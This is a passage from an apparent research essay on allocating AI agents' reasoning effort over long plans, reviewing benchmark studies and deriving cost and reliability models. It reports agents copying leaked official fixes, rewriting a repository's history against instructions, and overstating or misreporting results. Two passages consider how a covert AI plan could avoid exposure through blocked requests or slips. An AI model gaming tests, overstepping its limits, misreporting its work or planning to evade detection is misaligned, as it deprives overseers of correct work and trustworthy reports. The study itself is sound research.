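Sun and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 label what the agents did in a sample of runs. At higher effort, agents spent more of their time checking their own work. As the agent, Sonnet 5 averaged 6.6 checks at its lowest effort level and 12.3 at its highest on the Terminal-Bench tasks that it passed at both levels. On tasks that it failed at both, the average rose from 4.3 to 5.5. This comparison leaves out every task whose outcome changed between the two levels, so it cannot show how often extra checking turned a failure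 into a pass.

An agent can also check the wrong thing. In a DNA sequence design task, Sol at its highest effort reported that its answer met a numerical limit, but the benchmark's test rejected the answer. Sol's low-effort run passed. Doing more work also gives an agent more opportunities to do damage. When GLM-5.2 had to clean up a code repository, its maximum-effort run checked more, but it also rewrote the repository's history and removed a version that the task required it to keep. Its lower-effort run passed.

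Checking against something external may be more useful. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran agents 21,730 times across nine benchmarks and analysed the records from three. Agents that used tools to verify their results, such as by writing a test or comparing sources, were 13 to 87% more likely to succeed. This may be partly because an agent close to a solution has more to verify.

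Higher effort also made agents search more for existing answers. SWE-Bench Pro gives the agent a copy of a software project, and in the original version that copy's history could include the official repair. Sol read the official repair on 16% of tasks at low effort and 75% at extra-high effort. On one task, it wrote its own repair without reasoning for $0.19. At extra-high effort it did the same work, then found the official repair, copied it over its own, and spent $1.00.

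Sun and colleagues made a corrected version without the history and with very limited internet access. All eight models scored 11 to 30 percentage points lower on it at their highest effort level. Sol had improved from 61% at low effort to 77% at extra-high effort in the original version, but it scored 59% at both levels in the corrected one. Sonnet 5's gain of 25 points became a loss of 7. Five of the eight models still did better at their highest level than at their lowest, so the leak explains only part of the benefit of effort.

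Looking for an existing answer is often sensible. For example, the migration agent should search for a company document that defines "closed" before working out the meaning itself. But Sol at extra-high effort still tried to look up answers online in 68% of the corrected tasks, although the restrictions blocked every attempt. In a plan that depends on secrecy, blocked requests could alert somebody.

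### Earlier studies of overthinking

*The Danger of Overthinking* (Cuadron, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines overthinking as relying on internal reasoning instead of seeking feedback from the environment. An agent that overthinks might plan at length without acting, issue several commands without waiting for the first result, or declare a task finished without testing it. An AI judge scored this behaviour from 0 to 10 in about 4,000 runs on software tasks, and models with higher scores solved fewer tasks.

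Overthinking in this sense is different from high effort. OpenAI's o1 solved 29% of tasks at high effort and 21% at low effort, and its average overthinking score was slightly lower at high effort (2.4 compared with 2.8). The format of its tool calls had a larger effect. When Cuadron and colleagues let o1 use its built-in format, its success rate at high effort rose to 48% and its overthinking score fell to 1.1.

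Kapoor and colleagues compared effort levels directly and reported in their abstract that higher effort reduced accuracy in most runs. The result in the paper itself is weaker because it includes ties. Accuracy was equal or lower with higher effort in 21 of 36 combinations of model, agent program and benchmark. Even with no ties, if effort had no effect, at least 21 such results would occur by chance about one time in five. Most evaluations were single runs, and "high" effort for the three Claude models meant only 4,096 reasoning tokens. The result is a reason to doubt that more effort always helps, but it is weak evidence that more effort reduces accuracy.

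Mia and Amini (2026), in *Don't Overthink, Don't Underthink*, looked for both excessive and insufficient reasoning in a simple agent built from small models. On mathematics problems, a judge found excessive reasoning in 89% of answers from Phi-4-reasoning. That model was right 92% of the time, compared with 88% for Qwen3.5-4B, but took two and a half times as long to write its final answer. On the GAIA questions, which need research, Phi-4-reasoning took almost three times as long, and both models were right about 12% of the time.

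This study compares different models rather than effort levels, and it has little to do with long runs, because the agent made fewer than one tool call per task on average. Phi-4-reasoning reached the 4,096-token limit on 164 of the 165 GAIA questions. The judge found too little reasoning in 62% of the model's answers, but the limit may have cut many of those answers short.

### Where effort helps and where it does not

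Some newer tests found large benefits. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), agents had to complete series of five tasks, and in one version their tools changed partway through. At its lowest effort, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 55% of the series with stable tools and only 10% with changing ones. At its highest effort, it completed 100% and 90%. Each condition had only 20 series, but chance could hardly explain a rise from 2 completed series to 18. Its token use barely changed, because more reasoning led to fewer failed searches.

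*SWE-Test* (2026), which measures how well agents find security flaws, also found a benefit from higher effort. When GLM-5.1 received feedback on its attempts, it succeeded in 25% of them at low effort and 38% at high effort. Without feedback, it succeeded in 7% at low effort, 3% at medium effort and 18% at high effort. The drop at medium effort was from four successes to two in 60 attempts.

In other tests, some agents did worse with more reasoning. In *Reveree* (2026), a test of how well agents reverse-engineer software, Claude Opus did slightly worse at each higher effort level, but its scores correspond to 15, 14 and 13 successes out of 29, a difference of one task per level. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) found that high effort improved the overall scores of five models and lowered that of Kimi K3.1 Pro. In tasks where the agent had to notice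 a problem that nobody had assigned to it, Kimi's success rate fell from 52% to 27%. It generated more text at high effort but made 54 tool calls instead of 89, so it read less of the shared workspace that contained the problem. This fits Cuadron and colleagues' definition of overthinking.

More reasoning also does little to help an agent that has misunderstood what counts as success. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) asked agents to fix 200 software faults that had already been fixed. The agents should have left the code alone, but they changed it in 35 to 65% of cases. GPT-5.4 mini left it alone 61.5% of the time at low effort and 65.8% at extra-high effort, not a significant difference. When instructed to reproduce the fault first and do nothing if the fault was gone, it left the code alone 88.5% of the time.

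With the better instruction, GPT-5.4 mini was more likely to wrongly leave the code alone when an earlier repair was incomplete, doing so 94% of the time, up from 77%. The migration agent could make the same mistakes by uploading a correct batch again or by skipping one that was only half repaired. To avoid both, it would need to compare the batch with the original records.

More reasoning also does not make an agent's own report trustworthy. *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026) analysed 140 runs in which agents built statistical models. Agents often overstated how good their models were, and higher effort did not reduce this.

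### Escalation after a failure

Sun and colleagues recommend escalation, which means running the task at the lowest effort, checking the result, and starting again at the highest effort only if the check fails. Suppose a low-effort run costs $c_L$ and succeeds with probability $s$, and a high-effort run costs $c_H$. Escalation is cheaper on average than always using high effort if

$$c_L + (1-s)c_H < c_H, \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{c_L}{c_H} < s.$$

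Sol succeeds on about 76% of Terminal-Bench tasks at low effort, so trying each task at low effort first and retrying only the failures at high effort should save money if a low-effort run costs less than 76% as much as a high-effort one. This estimate is optimistic, because the tasks that fail at low effort are probably harder and cost more than average to retry.

Escalation raised Sol's success rate from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut its cost by 17.4% compared with always using extra-high effort. All eight models solved more Terminal-Bench tasks with escalation, but four cost more to run. DeepSeek V4 Flash's cost rose by 88%, which is possible only if its low-effort runs cost nearly as much as its highest-effort runs, or more.

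Sun and colleagues calculated these results from existing runs and counted a task as solved if either run had solved it, so escalation could not do worse than the highest effort alone. The comparison with extra-high effort also favors escalation, because Sol did better at high effort (85%). To separate the benefit of more effort from the benefit of a second attempt, they used the DeepSWE runs to compare three ways of making up to two attempts. The table shows success rates, with the average cost per task in brackets.

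| Model | Low, then low | Low, then extra high | Extra high, then extra high |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60% ($1.69) | 77% ($3.80) | 80% ($6.04) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 44% ($3.81) | 59% ($10.99) | 64% ($17.61) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 3% ($0.03) | 57% ($0.31) | 71% ($0.43) |

Higher effort on the retry helps. But when both methods allow a second attempt, starting at extra-high effort succeeds more often than escalation, though it costs more. Escalation mainly saves money on tasks that a cheap run can finish.

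Retrying also requires a check that reliably detects failure. In these experiments, retries depended on the benchmark's own test. The company's checks, such as comparing record counts, would miss some failures.

The failed attempt must also leave no lasting changes, because the retry starts from a clean copy of the task. Sol's results correspond to about 68 of 88 tasks solved at low effort and about 10 more after the retry. If half of the low-effort failures had done permanent damage, escalation would have solved about 73, no more than a single run at extra-high effort. The company could safely use escalation for a trial migration on copies of its records, or for uploading a single batch while the old system still exists.

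### Letting the model choose its own effort

An agent that could predict which tasks were hard would not need to fail at them first. Sun and colleagues tested whether models can do this by showing them each task description and asking them to choose the lowest effort level that would be enough. The models' choices were not consistently better than random assignment. On the original version of SWE-Bench Pro, for instance, Kimi K3 solved 79.5% of tasks with either method, and choosing its own effort levels reduced the cost by only 3.1%.

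The test may understate what models can do, because nearly all of them chose at low effort and under instructions not to explain their choice. But a task's description often leaves out what makes the task hard, such as the two meanings of "closed" in the migration.

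## Should careful reasoning be spread over many steps or kept for a few?

A single effort setting applies equally to the migration's 20 decisions and its 980 routine steps. An agent can instead choose its effort before each step, when it knows more about what the step involves. The right amount of effort for routine steps depends on how often errors in them make the plan fail.

### The migration in numbers

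Nobody has measured these error rates for a real migration, so the figures here are illustrative. Suppose that at low effort the agent makes a fatal error on 5% of the decisions and 0.1% of the routine steps, and that careful reasoning makes both rates ten times lower. A cheap step costs one unit of computing power and a careful step costs ten. For one more unit, the agent can check a routine step, which catches 90% of slips in time to repair them. If errors are independent, the chance of success is

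$$P = (1-e_r)^{980}\,(1-e_d)^{20},$$

where $e_r$ and $e_d$ are the rates of fatal error on routine steps and decisions.

| How the agent works | Chance of success | Cost in units |
|---|---|---|
| Low effort on every step | 13% | 1,000 |
| Careful reasoning on the decisions only | 34% | 1,180 |
| Careful reasoning on every step | 82% | 10,000 |
| Careful decisions, plus a check on each routine step | 82% | 2,160 |

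Reasoning carefully about decisions more than doubles the chance of success and takes 18% more computing power. Most of the remaining failures come from routine steps. Even an agent that never made a wrong decision would succeed only 38% of the time, because it would still make about one fatal slip per run on average. Careful reasoning on every step solves this problem, but the checks also solve it with about a fifth of the computing power.

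If a failed run did no harm, the company could start again until one succeeded. Each completed migration would then use about 7,400 units with low effort throughout, 3,500 with careful decisions, and 2,600 with both careful decisions and checks. Careful reasoning on every step would use 12,200 units, more than repeated runs with low effort throughout.

Careful reasoning on routine steps adds little if low-effort steps are much more reliable. At a fatal error rate of 0.001% per routine step, reasoning carefully only about the decisions gives a 90% chance of success. Extending careful reasoning to the other 980 steps would add less than one percentage point and take more than eight times as much total effort.

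### When a few careful steps are enough

What separates these two cases is the number of unrecovered slips that the agent can expect over all the routine steps together. With $n$ routine steps, a slip rate of $e$ and a share $c$ of slips caught and repaired, that number is

$$m = n\,e\,(1-c),$$

and the chance of having none is again about $\exp(-m)$, or 37% when $m$ is 1 and 90% when it is 0.1. An agent can therefore keep its careful reasoning for the decisions if $m$ is well below one. How far below depends on how much failure the company can accept.

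A slip rate that is harmless in one plan can ruin another, because $m$ depends on the whole plan. In the migration, checks lower $m$ from 0.98 to about 0.1. If the company had to upload ten times as many records but make the same 20 decisions, $m$ would be back at 0.98 even with the checks, and the chance of success would fall to 34%.

Checks also achieve less when some slips cause damage immediately. If half of the routine slips do this, a check that catches 90% of the rest removes only 45% of the total. The chance of success with careful decisions and checks then falls from 82% to 53%.

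### Dividing a fixed budget

An agent can divide a limited amount of reasoning among its steps in any proportion, and a short calculation gives the best division.

Let $a_i$ be the chance of a fatal error at step $i$ without extra reasoning, and suppose that $x_i$ units of extra reasoning reduce it to $a_i \exp(-b x_i)$. The number $b$ measures how quickly reasoning removes risk. When the risks are small, the chance of success is about

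$$\exp\left(-\sum_i a_i\, e^{-b x_i}\right),$$

so the agent should make the sum as small as its budget allows. A little more reasoning at step $i$ removes risk at a rate of $b\,a_i \exp(-b x_i)$ per unit. If that rate is higher at one step than at another, the agent can gain by moving some effort from the second to the first. At the best division, the rate therefore has the same value, $\lambda$, at every step that receives extra effort. Solving for $x_i$ gives

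$$x_i = \frac{1}{b}\ln\frac{b\,a_i}{\lambda} \quad\text{if } a_i > \frac{\lambda}{b}, \qquad x_i = 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

Every step that receives extra effort ends with the same remaining risk, $\lambda/b$, and steps that start below this level receive no extra effort. A larger budget lowers the level, so more steps receive extra effort.

In the migration, nine extra units make a step ten times safer, so $b$ is about 0.26. The first 306 extra units should go to the 20 decisions, about 15 units each, to reduce each one's risk of failure from 5% to 0.1%. At that point, another unit does as much good on a routine step as on a decision, so further effort has to be spread over all 1,000 steps. The chance of success is still only 37%, and halving the remaining risk would take another 2,700 units. With a total of 10,000 units, this allocation succeeds 90% of the time, compared with 82% when every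 step gets the same amount.

The cost of a slip and the chance of catching it enter as weights. If $a_i$ is now the chance of any error at step $i$, $c_i$ the chance that the agent catches and repairs it, and $L_i$ the loss if it does not, the agent should replace $a_i$ in the formula with

$$w_i = a_i\,(1-c_i)\,L_i.$$

An easy step can therefore deserve more care than a hard one. Suppose an agent gets a hard decision wrong 5% of the time but repairs 99% of those errors. It mistypes the command to delete the old system only 0.1% of the time, but can never repair that error. The chance of an unrepaired error is then 0.05% for the decision and 0.1% for the deletion, so if both errors would cause equal losses, the deletion should get careful reasoning first.

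Checks work by raising $c_i$. In the example, one unit of checking improves a routine step's reliability as much as nine units of reasoning, so the agent should add the checks first. With the checks in place, about 24 extra units on each decision give the whole plan a 90% chance of success. The total is about 2,500 units, a quarter of what the plan would need without checks.

The number $b$ can also differ between steps. It is close to zero when the agent lacks the information to make a decision, such as what "closed" meant in the old system. The formula also assumes that each unit of reasoning helps a little less than the one before. This assumption can be wrong, since some problems can be solved only after a lot of reasoning, and higher effort sometimes led agents to damage work that was already correct.

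### Learning from single steps

A real agent does not know these risks, so it has to estimate which steps need effort. In ARES, a small model picks low, medium or high effort before each step. To train it, Yang and colleagues took successful runs and had the agent attempt each step three times at each effort level. They labelled the step with the lowest level that produced the right action all three times. The small model then learned to read the history, write a few sentences about how hard the next step looked, and predict its label.

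In the training data, 28% of steps in customer service, 50% in research and 64% in web browsing were labelled as needing high effort, far above the migration's 2%. The trained model's choices could differ from these labels. The table compares the trained model with fixed effort levels, using OpenAI's small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b as the agent. Savings are in reasoning tokens, relative to high effort at every step.

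| Test | Low | Medium | High | ARES | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAU-Bench, retail customer service | 35.0% | 47.3% | 54.8% | 58.5% | 53% |
| TAU-Bench, airline customer service | 32.0% | 42.0% | 38.0% | 42.0% | 85% |
| BrowseComp-Plus, research | 8.0% | 34.0% | 42.7% | 41.3% | 42% |
| WebArena, web browsing | 37.4% | 42.6% | 45.0% | 46.5% | 45% |

The customer service results were obtained after a second stage of training by trial and error, which rewarded the small model for completed tasks and penalized it for effort. Without that stage, ARES matched high effort on the retail tasks and used 35% fewer tokens.

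ARES roughly matched the success rate of high effort with about half the tokens, but there is little evidence that it did better than high effort. Its gain on the retail tasks was about four tasks out of roughly 115, a total inferred from the token counts. On the airline tasks, medium effort throughout did just as well as ARES and used about a quarter fewer tokens. A fixed effort level can therefore work as well as choosing one at every step, although someone has to find the right level first.

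Performance on the research tasks probably collapsed at low effort because the agent stopped searching much too soon, not because it made mistakes in individual steps. It averaged 4.6 steps at low effort and 55.4 at high effort.

Yang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Think Fast and Slow*, trained agents to choose among four depths of thought. At the shallowest, the agent acts at once. At the next two, it first assesses its situation or reflects on earlier steps, and at the deepest it imagines the results of several possible actions. To train their system, CogRouter, they have the model write new reasoning at all four depths for each step of a successful run, while keeping the action the same. The depths that make the model more confident in that action then receive more of the credit for the success.

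On simulated household tasks (ALFWorld) and simulated science experiments (ScienceWorld), the small model Qwen2.5-7B succeeded 82.3% of the time on average with CogRouter. It succeeded 68.3% of the time after GRPO, a common training method that gives every step of a run equal credit. CogRouter also used 62% fewer tokens. On the household tasks, it thought at the deepest level on 12.3% of steps and acted at once on 55%, while the GRPO agent thought at the deepest level on 77%.

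Yang, Ye and colleagues report that CogRouter used its deepest level of thought on 7.6% of steps across all the science tasks, but they give the same figure for short tasks alone. The figure for long tasks was 22.4%, so the true overall share is probably higher than 7.6%. Longer tasks in this test needed deep thought on a larger share of their steps, whereas the longer version of the migration adds only routine uploads.

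Only part of CogRouter's gain of 14 percentage points comes from better-placed effort. Its training also used four versions of every successful step and assigned credit differently, and either change could make an agent better at the task itself.

The two systems also used high effort at different times. In the science tasks, CogRouter used the deepest level on 21.9% of steps at the start of a run and on 6.8% later, and near the end it almost always acted immediately. On WebArena, ARES mostly chose low effort for the first few steps and high effort more often as the pages and the history became more complicated. It chose high effort most often when the agent had to go back from a wrong page or change its plan. An agent that reasons carefully at the start and then executes would suit the science tasks much better than the web tasks.

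### Learning from the whole run

An action can look right and still cause problems later, so other systems learn from the outcome of the whole run. Jali, Nayak and Joshi (2026), in *Not All Turns Are Equally Hard*, tested this on mathematics problems that a model had split into sub-questions. In their system, TAB, a small model gives each sub-question a budget of 256 to 4,096 tokens. Training rewards the small model for a correct final answer and penalises it if the whole solution exceeds a total token limit.

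TAB used up to 35% fewer tokens than either giving every sub-question the same budget or letting an untrained model choose the budgets, with equal or better accuracy. When TAB could see all the sub-questions in advance, it saved up to 40%. Knowing the sub-questions in advance therefore helps with dividing a budget, though apparently not by much. The migration agent would lack some of that knowledge because it cannot foresee every decision.

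In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026) studied a related choice, in which an agent at each step either writes a new plan before acting or continues with its old one. They reason that a new plan is worth writing only if the expected improvement outweighs the drawbacks. They count instability among those drawbacks, because an agent that keeps changing its plan may undo its own progress.

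They first had Llama-3.3-70B write a plan at fixed intervals in two games: a search through a partly hidden network, and Crafter, a simple survival game similar to Minecraft. In both, the agent did best when it planned at some intermediate interval rather than at every step or never. In the network search, the agent that planned at every step retraced its path most often. Telling models to plan only when necessary did not work reliably, and they often ended up planning always or never.

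Paglieri and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, on games in which a larger model had planned every 2 to 12 steps, or at about a fifth of the steps on average. Further training by trial and error rewarded progress in the game and penalized each token in a plan. The trained agent scored 0.387 in Crafter, slightly above the untrained 70B model's 0.379, and generated 85% fewer tokens. Part of that reduction must come from practice at the game, which the larger model never had. The planning agent also did better than an 8B agent that had the same two stages of training but no plans, which is a fairer comparison.

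The clearest support for keeping careful reasoning for a few steps comes from games of Crafter in which a person wrote the trained agent's plans. With these plans, the agent collected diamonds and so completed the game, which it never did with its own plans. It could evidently carry out the necessary actions but had lacked a good enough plan.

A reward for a whole run does not show which step's reasoning made the difference. *PORA* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent updating a calendar from conflicting records. With short reasoning, the agent writes a wrong entry and later needs two repairs, while with longer reasoning it gets the entry right the first time. The longer reasoning uses more tokens at that step. It may save work overall, but it may also leave too few tokens for something harder later. Nobody can tell which choice was better until the task ends.

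PORA therefore measures the value of reasoning by finishing the task twice. During training, it saves the complete state of a run at some step and continues from there with a short allowance for that step, and then again with a long one. Both continuations follow the same rules for the rest of the task. If $Y$ is the quality of the final result and $C$ the total amount of processing from that step on, the comparison gives

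$$q = Y_{\text{long}} - Y_{\text{short}}, \qquad g = \frac{C_{\text{short}} - C_{\text{long}}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ puts the saving on a common scale. A small controller learns to predict $q$ and $g$ from the history. In use, the agent runs only one continuation, and it reasons at length if

$$\hat{q} + 0.05\,\hat{g} \ge \text{price of the budget used},$$

where the hats mark predictions. The price rises when little of the budget remains for the steps still to come, so it does the same job as $\lambda$ in the derivation. The idea of valuing computation by the improvement it brings is older than language models, and Yan and colleagues trace it back to work by Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald in 1991.

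In some of the tests, the agent had 8,192 reasoning tokens for up to 20 steps, with an allowance of either 128 or 1,024 tokens per step. If it took all 20 steps and used its full allowance each time, it could have had the larger allowance on at most six of them. The table compares PORA with the same agent using a fixed allowance.

| Test | Tasks | Always short | Always long | PORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
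| Memory stored as labelled entries | 155 | 74.2% | 73.5% | 77.4% |
| Memory searched by similarity | 155 | 71.0% | 74.8% | 81.3% |
| Memory kept as a running summary | 155 | 79.4% | 83.9% | 81.3% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 126 | 68.3% | 73.0% | 73.8% |
| Retail customer service | 40 | 70.0% | 70.0% | 72.5% |
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 500 | 91.8% | 95.0% | 95.4% |

PORA did better than short reasoning in all six tests and better than long reasoning in five. Most of its leads over long reasoning are small, such as one extra problem out of 126 in programming and one extra conversation out of 40 in customer service. More convincingly, it used half as many tokens on the programming problems as the agent that always reasoned at length. When Yan and colleagues trained the controller on the same results assigned to the wrong steps, it solved 83 programming problems instead of 93, which suggests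 that the original controller had learned something about which steps benefit from more reasoning.

### Do these results apply to long plans?

The tests are much shorter than the migration, and the agents fail much more often per step. At high effort, the agent in the ARES study completed 54.8% of its retail tasks, which took about 14 steps each. If every failure came from a single fatal error, the agent made one on about 4% of its steps, 40 times the illustrative rate of 0.1% for routine steps. The experiments therefore show how to divide effort when many steps are hard, but not whether low-effort steps fail 0.1% or 0.001% of the time. In the migration, whether careful decisions are enough depends on which rate is correct.

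The training methods would also have trouble detecting rare errors. ARES can label a step as easy after three correct attempts at low effort. A step that goes wrong 1% of the time passes this test 97% of the time, and one that goes wrong 10% of the time still passes 73% of the time. PORA has a similar problem. If longer reasoning cut a fatal error rate from 0.1% to 0.01%, it would change the outcome in about one pair of runs in 1,100. Yan and colleagues trained some of their controllers on two dozen pairs or fewer. In one controller's last round of training, eight of the ten pairs produced results of equal quality.

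All five systems learned to raise the average success rate, which counts a harmless failure the same as a ruinous one. The labels in ARES record whether low effort finds the right action, but not how much harm a wrong action would do, so they capture $a_i$ but leave out $c_i$ and $L_i$. If an agent correctly issued the command to delete the old system three times out of three, ARES could label that step as suitable for low effort. PORA follows each run to the end, so it does count later consequences, but only to the extent that the test's score reflects them. If a benchmark restores its database after every task, its score can't reflect that a real company would have lost its records permanently.

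Some critical steps also look routine. One example is the command that left GPT-5 building a website in the wrong folder, which any system that judges steps by their difficulty would probably have rated as easy. Missing a few such steps can make a plan much less likely to succeed. In the version of the migration where routine steps almost never fail, careful decisions give a 90% chance of success. If the agent mistakes four of the 20 decisions for routine steps and gives them low effort, that chance falls to 74%.

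A fixed rule can protect against part of this. The company can list the commands that nobody can undo, such as deleting the old system or emailing outsiders, and require careful reasoning or a person's approval before each one, however easy it looks. If there are ten of them, careful reasoning adds only 90 units to the plan's total. But the rule would not have saved GPT-5's website, because changing folders is harmless in itself.

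Other evidence suggests that low-effort steps can be better than the amount of reasoning before them implies. A step taken without new reasoning can still benefit from earlier reasoning. *When Should Agents Think?* (2026) measures how far existing reasoning supports later actions by having the agent generate those actions repeatedly. Training can also make explicit reasoning less necessary. When Paglieri and colleagues penalised their agent more heavily for planning, it wrote fewer plans without doing much worse, and they suggest that some of the planning had become part of its ordinary behaviour. Gwern similarly argues that steps which need reasoning now will become routine for later models.

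### What the two answers imply for computing power

If a few decisions settle the outcome, a long plan needs only slightly more computing power than it would with low effort at every step. Chips that could run 1,000 copies of the migration at low effort could run about 850 if those few decisions were made carefully, but only 100 if every step needed careful reasoning. The savings from limiting careful reasoning to a few steps grow with the gap in computing power between low-effort and careful steps. With the hundredfold gap that Ord considered, assuming the highest effort throughout could overstate the computing power a plan needs by a factor of more than 30.

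With a 0.1% slip rate, an agent that reasons carefully only about its decisions has a 34% chance of success, so those who expect a ruinous slip sooner or later are right about this case. But the agent doesn't have to reason carefully about all 1,000 steps. Where checks work, it can be as reliable as if it did, using about twice the compute of the least demanding plan, and the same chips could run about 460 copies of it.

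These ratios leave out the cost of reading the history, which was most of the total cost in the long software tasks that Sun and colleagues analysed. If reading adds five units to every model call, the migration costs about 6,200 units with careful reasoning only at the decisions and 15,000 with careful reasoning at every step, which is only about two and a half times as much. Checks also become expensive if a model has to read the whole history for each one, bringing the total to about 12,100 units. The company would do better to compare the record counts and invoice totals with ordinary software, which costs almost nothing.

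A covert plan cannot rely on checks to the same extent, because catching a slip does not help once somebody else has noticed it. Its designers could use fewer steps that might expose it, reason carefully before each of those steps, or depend on a model whose low-effort actions almost never go wrong. With 10,000 steps that could each expose the plan, a slip rate of 0.001% per step would leave a 90% chance of avoiding exposure, and 0.01% would leave 37%. Low effort would be enough for nearly all of the plan at the lower rate, but at the higher rate the agent would need careful reasoning on thousands of steps, making the plan several times as expensive to run.
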